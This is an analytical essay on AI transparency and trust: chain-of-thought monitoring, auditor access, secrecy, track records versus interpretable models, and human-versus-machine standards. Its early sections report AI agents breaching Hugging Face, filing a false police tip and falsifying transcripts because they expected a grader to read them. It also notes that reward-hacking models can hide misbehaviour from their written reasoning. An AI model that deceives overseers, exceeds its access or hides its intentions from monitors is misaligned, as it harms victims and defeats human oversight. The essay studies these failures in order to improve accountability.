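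Developers still read the reasoning they withhold from users. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists automated monitoring of agents' reasoning among several layers of defence. But a readable trail helps only if someone reads it in time. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's own estimate that its current monitoring system, had it been running in July, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

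Outside evaluators sometimes see more of a model's reasoning than users do. METR had access to GPT-5's reasoning during a safety evaluation, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack received a great deal of unedited chain-of-thought text. Henry points out that the investigators could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. They therefore could not test the faithfulness of its reasoning, which made up much of the text, by changing a line and seeing whether the model's behaviour changed.

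*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than question a system and read its answers. Access to the system's internal numbers allows stronger tests, and documents about training and deployment help auditors decide what to test. Unusually, the Hugging Face investigators could read the model's reasoning but could not even question it. More access might still not have been enough. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, whom Henry quotes, wrote in December 2025 that most techniques worked poorly on large models acting over long periods in complex environments.

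### The case for scrutiny

In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI undermines accountability when people cannot monitor it, and that developers should not make AI more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinize. They wrote in November, after a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. In one case, Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department.

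The argument builds on an idea O'Keefe and others proposed a year earlier. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises it as a duty to design AI agents that refuse illegal actions even when those actions would benefit the people they work for. The law already expects this of human agents, who remain responsible for their own offences. An AI agent cannot go to prison, so courts and regulators need some other way to find out whether it follows the law and who should be held responsible if it doesn't.

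A record of actions alone may not be enough, because legal liability often depends on what someone knew or intended. Huq's *When Autonomous AI Breaks the Law* describes an example from the Law Commission of England and Wales in which an AI system makes false statements to investors without any employee knowing. The company may escape criminal liability if nobody can prove the knowledge or recklessness that the offence requires.

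A readable chain of thought might show that the system chose the false figures deliberately. That would not prove that anyone at the company knew, but a monitor's warning that staff ignored would be important evidence. A company that cannot read its system's reasoning receives no such warnings and may find it easier to plead ignorance, which creates a perverse incentive to leave the reasoning unreadable. The Law Commission does not think a gap in liability automatically justifies new law, since people can also cause harm without being legally responsible.

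### The case for withholding

One reason to keep a chain of thought secret is commercial. Competitors can learn from it how a model approaches difficult problems, and they can train their own models on it. This is a good argument against publishing the full text, but a weaker one against showing it to an examiner who has to keep it confidential.

Companies can also use secrecy to avoid criticism. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, describes patients who lost insurance cover for nursing and rehabilitation that their doctors considered necessary. Their insurer, UnitedHealth, used a system called nH Predict. A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's rate of refusing such care more than doubled after it introduced the system. The company resisted disclosure for years. In March 2026 a federal court ordered it to hand over documents including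 policies, training materials, employees' performance records and information about its AI review board. These documents might show whether staff felt free to overrule the system, which even a perfect log of its calculations could not show.

Privacy is another problem, because the reasoning behind an insurance decision may repeat a patient's diagnosis, and an auditor looking for a pattern needs to read about thousands of patients. According to LawAI, experts assembled by the US Government Accountability Office listed auditing models that contain sensitive information as one of 13 privacy challenges. A company could remove names or restrict where auditors work. A patient's own privacy is a poor reason to withhold the reasoning in their case from them, although the text may mention other people.

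The concern about writing for an audience is specific to AI. Korbak and colleagues point out that training usually scores only a model's final answer, so its reasoning may contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. If users could read this reasoning, they would complain about rude or alarming passages, and the developer might train the model to stop writing them. Experiments with reward hacking have shown that a model can continue to misbehave after it stops writing about it.

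This is mainly an argument against training on the reasoning. A developer could show the text to users and refuse to train on their reactions, though commercial pressure would make refusing harder. Confidential evaluators create less pressure, but keeping their reactions out of training may not fully solve the problem. The agents in the Hugging Face case falsified their transcripts merely because they expected a grader to read them.

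Aviation has a similar problem with cockpit voice recorders, which record pilots' conversations. Pilots might speak less freely if their employers or the public could listen at any time. International rules therefore generally reserve the recordings for accident investigators, although an authority can release them if the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations. Developers could treat raw reasoning in much the same way, with full access for independent investigators and a published account of their findings. For this to work, someone other than the developer must decide whether to investigate and which transcripts the investigators receive.

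Users would still have to rely on other people's judgement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers publish standardised measurements of how clear, coherent and faithful their models' reasoning is. The Forum is an association of AI companies, so its members would be grading their own products unless someone else ran the tests. A good score could help a hospital choose between two models, but the family asking about one patient's discharge would still need the record of that decision.

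## Can trust be justified without a trail of reasoning?

A hospital might choose to use a program that recommends when to discharge patients because its last 10,000 recommendations had good results, even though nobody can follow its reasoning. Yann LeCun defended this kind of evidence by asking how important it is that a taxi driver be interpretable. Passengers don't ask how a driver plans a route or recognises a red light, because they know that nearly all taxi rides end safely in the right place.

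Zacharias and colleagues quote the remark and reply in a footnote that this works until you are rushing for a flight and the driver takes you to the wrong local airport. They add that in many applications, people care more about understanding and correcting a decision than about getting the best possible one. In the airport example, a very short trail is enough, because the passenger only needs to know which airport the driver is heading for, early enough to correct him.

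### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Medicine supports LeCun's view better than taxis do. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

Plausible reasoning has also led people to choose harmful treatments. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that they were wrong. Many people also expected high doses of vitamins to prevent disease. But when researchers gave large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, they stopped the trial early because more of these participants were developing lung cancer and dying than in the comparison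 group.

However, a clinical trial is better evidence than an ordinary record of success. If 90% of people recover from a cold within two weeks of taking a pill, its record looks excellent even if the pill does nothing. A trial compares people who take the pill with similar people who don't. An AI system's record should likewise be compared with that of the doctors or older software it would replace.

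*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) responds to the charge that putting interpretability ahead of accuracy may be a "lethal prejudice", because patients can die from errors that a more accurate system would have avoided. It argues that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems, which gives designers a reason to build them. Suppose doctors are right 85% of the time on their own. If they follow a 95%-accurate black box in only 40% of cases and use their own judgment in the rest, they will be right 89% of the time overall. If they instead follow a 92%-accurate interpretable system in 90% of cases, they will be right 91.3% of the time.

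This reply depends on the doctors staying reluctant, and a convincing trial might change their minds. Their preference may also be a poor guide to what helps them, since people in several of the experiments liked explanations that did not improve their decisions.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, ask how scientists can be justified in believing a computer simulation when nobody could go through all its steps. They adapt the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a reliable espresso machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, but a lucky cup from an unreliable machine gives no such assurance.

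Computational reliabilism applies this idea to simulations. A person is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it, even if they cannot follow the calculation. Durán and Formanek also require reasons for calling the simulation reliable, which Goldman's theory does not. These reasons can come from four sources:

- verification and validation, where verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world;
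- robustness analysis, which tests whether models built in different ways give the same result;
- the history of successes and failures of the techniques used to build the simulation;
- expert knowledge, which shapes the simulation's assumptions and helps to identify implausible results.

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic. They give more weight to verification and validation, though they accept that climate scientists have to depend more on expertise because data are scarce.

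One example of robustness analysis compares two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. The first represented individual people and their contacts, while the second divided the population into areas linked by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second showed 5–10% more of the population affected because it left out the detailed structure of people's contacts. Their agreement is a reason to believe the predicted timing. But the researchers gave both simulations the same starting conditions, so a mistake in those could have made both wrong.

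This theory requires much more knowledge than a taxi passenger has. Verification, for instance, requires someone to know what the program is supposed to calculate. That is possible when people wrote the equations, but no one wrote the rules that a neural network learned. A user of a language model therefore has to depend more on the other sources. Durán and Formanek warn that a technique's history can also mislead when someone applies the technique in a completely different field. They admit that they cannot say where the chain of reasons for believing that a simulation is reliable should end.

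### How many successes are enough?

Suppose a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials (exactly 29,956), or about 47,000 if one trial fails.

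| Upper bound on the failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at 100 trials a day | Time at one trial a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days | 6 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 days | 58 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 days | 577 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 82 years | 57,700 years |

Whether a bound on the failure rate is low enough depends on how much harm a failure does. Zacharias and colleagues contrast an autonomous forklift that may drop a pallet with military systems whose mistakes may kill people. If a dropped pallet costs $200, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 adds two cents to the average cost of a trip. If a failure destroys a $50 million aircraft, the same rate adds $5,000 to the average cost of a mission, not counting harm to the crew.

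Developers can accumulate trials faster in simulation. The Air Force report cites a 2018 figure for the self-driving car company Waymo, which simulated up to 25,000 cars driving a total of 8 million miles a day. If each mile were an independent trial, a single day without a failure would give an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 2.7 million miles. But this bound would apply only to the simulated roads, which could not test whether the cars would notice a hazard that the programmers had left out.

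Real trials may also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Ten thousand trips down the same street in dry weather show little about how a car handles ice. Developers also change their systems. The report describes how Tesla's cars share what each one learns, so today's cars differ slightly from the ones that produced last year's record. Finally, a record includes only the failures that someone notices. If a program misses a cancer and nobody finds out, the hospital may count the case as a success.

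### Success for the wrong reason

Even a large and honestly reported track record may not apply to new conditions. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a neural network that relied partly on the word "portable", which was printed on some X-ray images and identified the type of X-ray machine. Such a network can be accurate in the hospital where researchers tested it and much less accurate in one with different equipment.

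Using a prediction can also change the conditions that made it accurate. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true of past patients because doctors usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. A hospital that used these ratings to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that made the ratings accurate. The researchers preferred a less accurate but transparent model in which they could correct the weight given to asthma.

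A defender of track records could rightly reply that the hospital should test the network separately for each use, because predicting who will die under current care is a different task from deciding who needs care. But somebody first has to realise that the task has changed, and seeing the weight the network gives to asthma is one way to do so.

A track record can lead people to credit the wrong part of a system. The self-driving car company Motional describes a test in which a car correctly stopped for a cyclist. CW-Net, a tool for explaining the car's decisions, showed that the experimental planning system was not taking the cyclist into account. The safety driver became more cautious, and later analysis found that a backup system had applied the brakes. Anyone counting only successful stops would have credited the planner. Motional is reporting on its own technology, but the example shows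 how reading part of a trail can reveal a weakness before it causes a failure.

### Is there a trade-off with accuracy?

People would have little reason to rely on track records alone if they could have equally accurate systems that they understood. Rudin argues that they often can, because the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is frequently a myth. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 pieces of information, and its owner keeps the formula secret.

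On data from Broward County in Florida, COMPAS was no more accurate than a model with three rules. That model predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

An algorithm found these rules by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, for example, it adds a rule only if that reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The number of possible rule lists is enormous, but the algorithm found the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

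Rudin found a similar result when she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid. The accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped the team much more than the choice of algorithm, because it exposed faults in the data and false assumptions about how it was collected.

These examples involve data that already come in meaningful categories, such as age and number of offences. Nobody has a three-rule model that can read X-rays or prove theorems. Rudin accepts that neural networks have brought major gains in accuracy on images, but she thinks developers can build some interpretability into them without losing accuracy. Motional reports that CW-Net changed driving performance by less than 1%. For language, Zacharias and colleagues cite the computer scientist Peter Norvig, who took the success of statistical models as evidence that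 designing for transparency may give worse results.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) recommends that people making high-stakes decisions always try to build an interpretable model as accurate as the black box, because even one error may be too many. Rudin proposes that companies selling black boxes should at least have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Buyers could then see how much accuracy, if any, they would gain by accepting a system they cannot understand.

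### Contesting a single decision

A good average is little comfort to someone who thinks that their own case went wrong. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of the entries on a form with 130 entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one:

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

Rudin reports that recording mistakes have sometimes determined whether a defendant got bail. Suppose a clerk records four prior offences for a 30-year-old who has three. Under the three-rule model, the defendant can show that this mistake changed the prediction from no arrest to arrest. A 19-year-old man with no record can object that the model predicts his arrest from his age and sex alone. Neither could make these objections if he knew only the model's overall success rate.

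Rudin doesn't think a second model can solve the problem by explaining the black box. If its explanations match the original model's predictions 90% of the time, 10% are wrong and nobody knows which. Even an explanation that always matches may misdescribe how the original model reached its predictions. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so an explanation might attribute a prediction to race when the original model had used only age and criminal history. A defendant who challenged that explanation would be disputing something the original model hadn't done.

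### Do people meet the same standard?

Judges and bank managers cannot fully explain their decisions either. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) suspect that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. They quote a researcher who says that a human credit checker is more likely to approve a loan for a well-groomed applicant than for an unshaven one. The checker might sincerely attribute the decision to income. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often don't know what influenced them and can invent a plausible reason afterwards.

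Zerilli and colleagues do not conclude that a good record is enough. They point out that nobody can appeal against a decision without knowing its basis, and they support some form of right to an explanation. But they oppose requiring disclosure of a machine's inner workings when a person would give only a few sentences about the most important factors. They would rather have machines explained as people are, in everyday terms of goals and beliefs.

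A short explanation of this kind is often enough for the person affected. An applicant who learns that the bank considered her income too low can produce her payslips. But the explanation would not reveal a prejudice against unshaven applicants, because the stated reason leaves it out. An investigator could look for that prejudice much as researchers do in the hint tests, by submitting the same application repeatedly with one detail changed. This is easier with a machine, because a human credit checker would remember the first version.

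Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* accepts that people are opaque but argues that their opacity is less dangerous than that of AI. Human decision-making has changed slowly, is similar from one person to another, and has long been familiar to us. AI systems learn from different data, follow different instructions and change quickly. Hill's extreme example is an AI that finds a strange way to fulfil its instructions and turns the universe into paper clips, which no human decision-maker would do. A more ordinary worry is that AI will discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect.

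Hill's argument helps to explain why the taxi driver is a misleading comparison. A driving test of about an hour provides almost no evidence about rare failures, according to the 3/*n* rule. The examiner can still pass a candidate because she already knows a great deal about people. She expects someone who stops for a child on foot to stop for a child on a scooter, and she knows that drivers want to survive and that they drive worse when tired. She knows much of this because she has a similar mind, which is a benefit of cognitive congruence. A self-driving car that passes the same test lacks this benefit, so it needs a much longer record to justify the same confidence.

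People may overestimate this shared understanding. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think that people demand more transparency from algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide, as Emma Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society. This is a good reason to doubt that we know why a judge refused bail, but Hill's argument requires only that we can roughly predict what kinds of decisions people will make. A passenger can be confident that the driver will brake for a child without knowing why he chose the tunnel over the bridge.

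Hill allows that there might be no relevant difference between AI and people if there were only one kind of AI, it changed as slowly as people do, and we had observed it for a long time. A widely used model that its developer had stopped updating would come closer to meeting these conditions than most current systems. But all its copies would have the same faults, so they could all fail in the same situation. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard, but only in certain kinds of situations.

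### Matching the evidence to the decision

A record of success can more fully replace a trail of reasoning when people see the outcome soon, similar decisions recur, and someone can reverse a mistake.

| Decision | Outcome seen soon? | Recurs? | Reversible? | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading postcodes on parcels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Record of success |
| Driving a taxi | Yes | Yes | Not after a serious crash | Long record in similar conditions, beginning with tests where failures do no harm |
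| Reading a scan for cancer | Often not | Yes | Sometimes | Controlled trial, plus a doctor's own examination of the scan |
| Deciding on bail | Only for people released | Yes | Partly | Rules and reasons that the defendant can dispute |
| Launching a military strike | Sometimes | Rarely in the same conditions | No | Inputs, assumptions and reasoning that people check beforehand |

The post office can easily learn from its mistakes. When a machine misreads a postcode, the parcel goes to the wrong town, somebody sends it back, and a manager can count how often this happens. An explanation of how the machine reads postcodes might help engineers improve it, but customers don't need one.

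When a program misreads a cancer scan, the mistake may take years to come to light, and by then the developer may have replaced the program. A doctor can compensate by examining the same scan. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously in medicine, but not against every medical AI system that lacks explanations.

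Courts make bail decisions often enough to produce a long record, but part of it is always missing. If a court detains someone because a program predicted another arrest, nobody finds out whether that person would have been arrested again if released. The program's false alarms are therefore much harder to count than the arrests it failed to predict. A defendant may also have a legal right to an explanation, however good the record is.

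For a rare and irreversible decision, nobody can collect 30,000 relevant trials. If the question is precise enough, a certificate can settle it without a track record or an account of the method. Otherwise people have to examine the reasoning before they act, and test as many of its inputs and assumptions as they can. A commander who can do neither in the time available has little basis for trusting a machine's recommendation, even if the machine has performed well in thousands of exercises.
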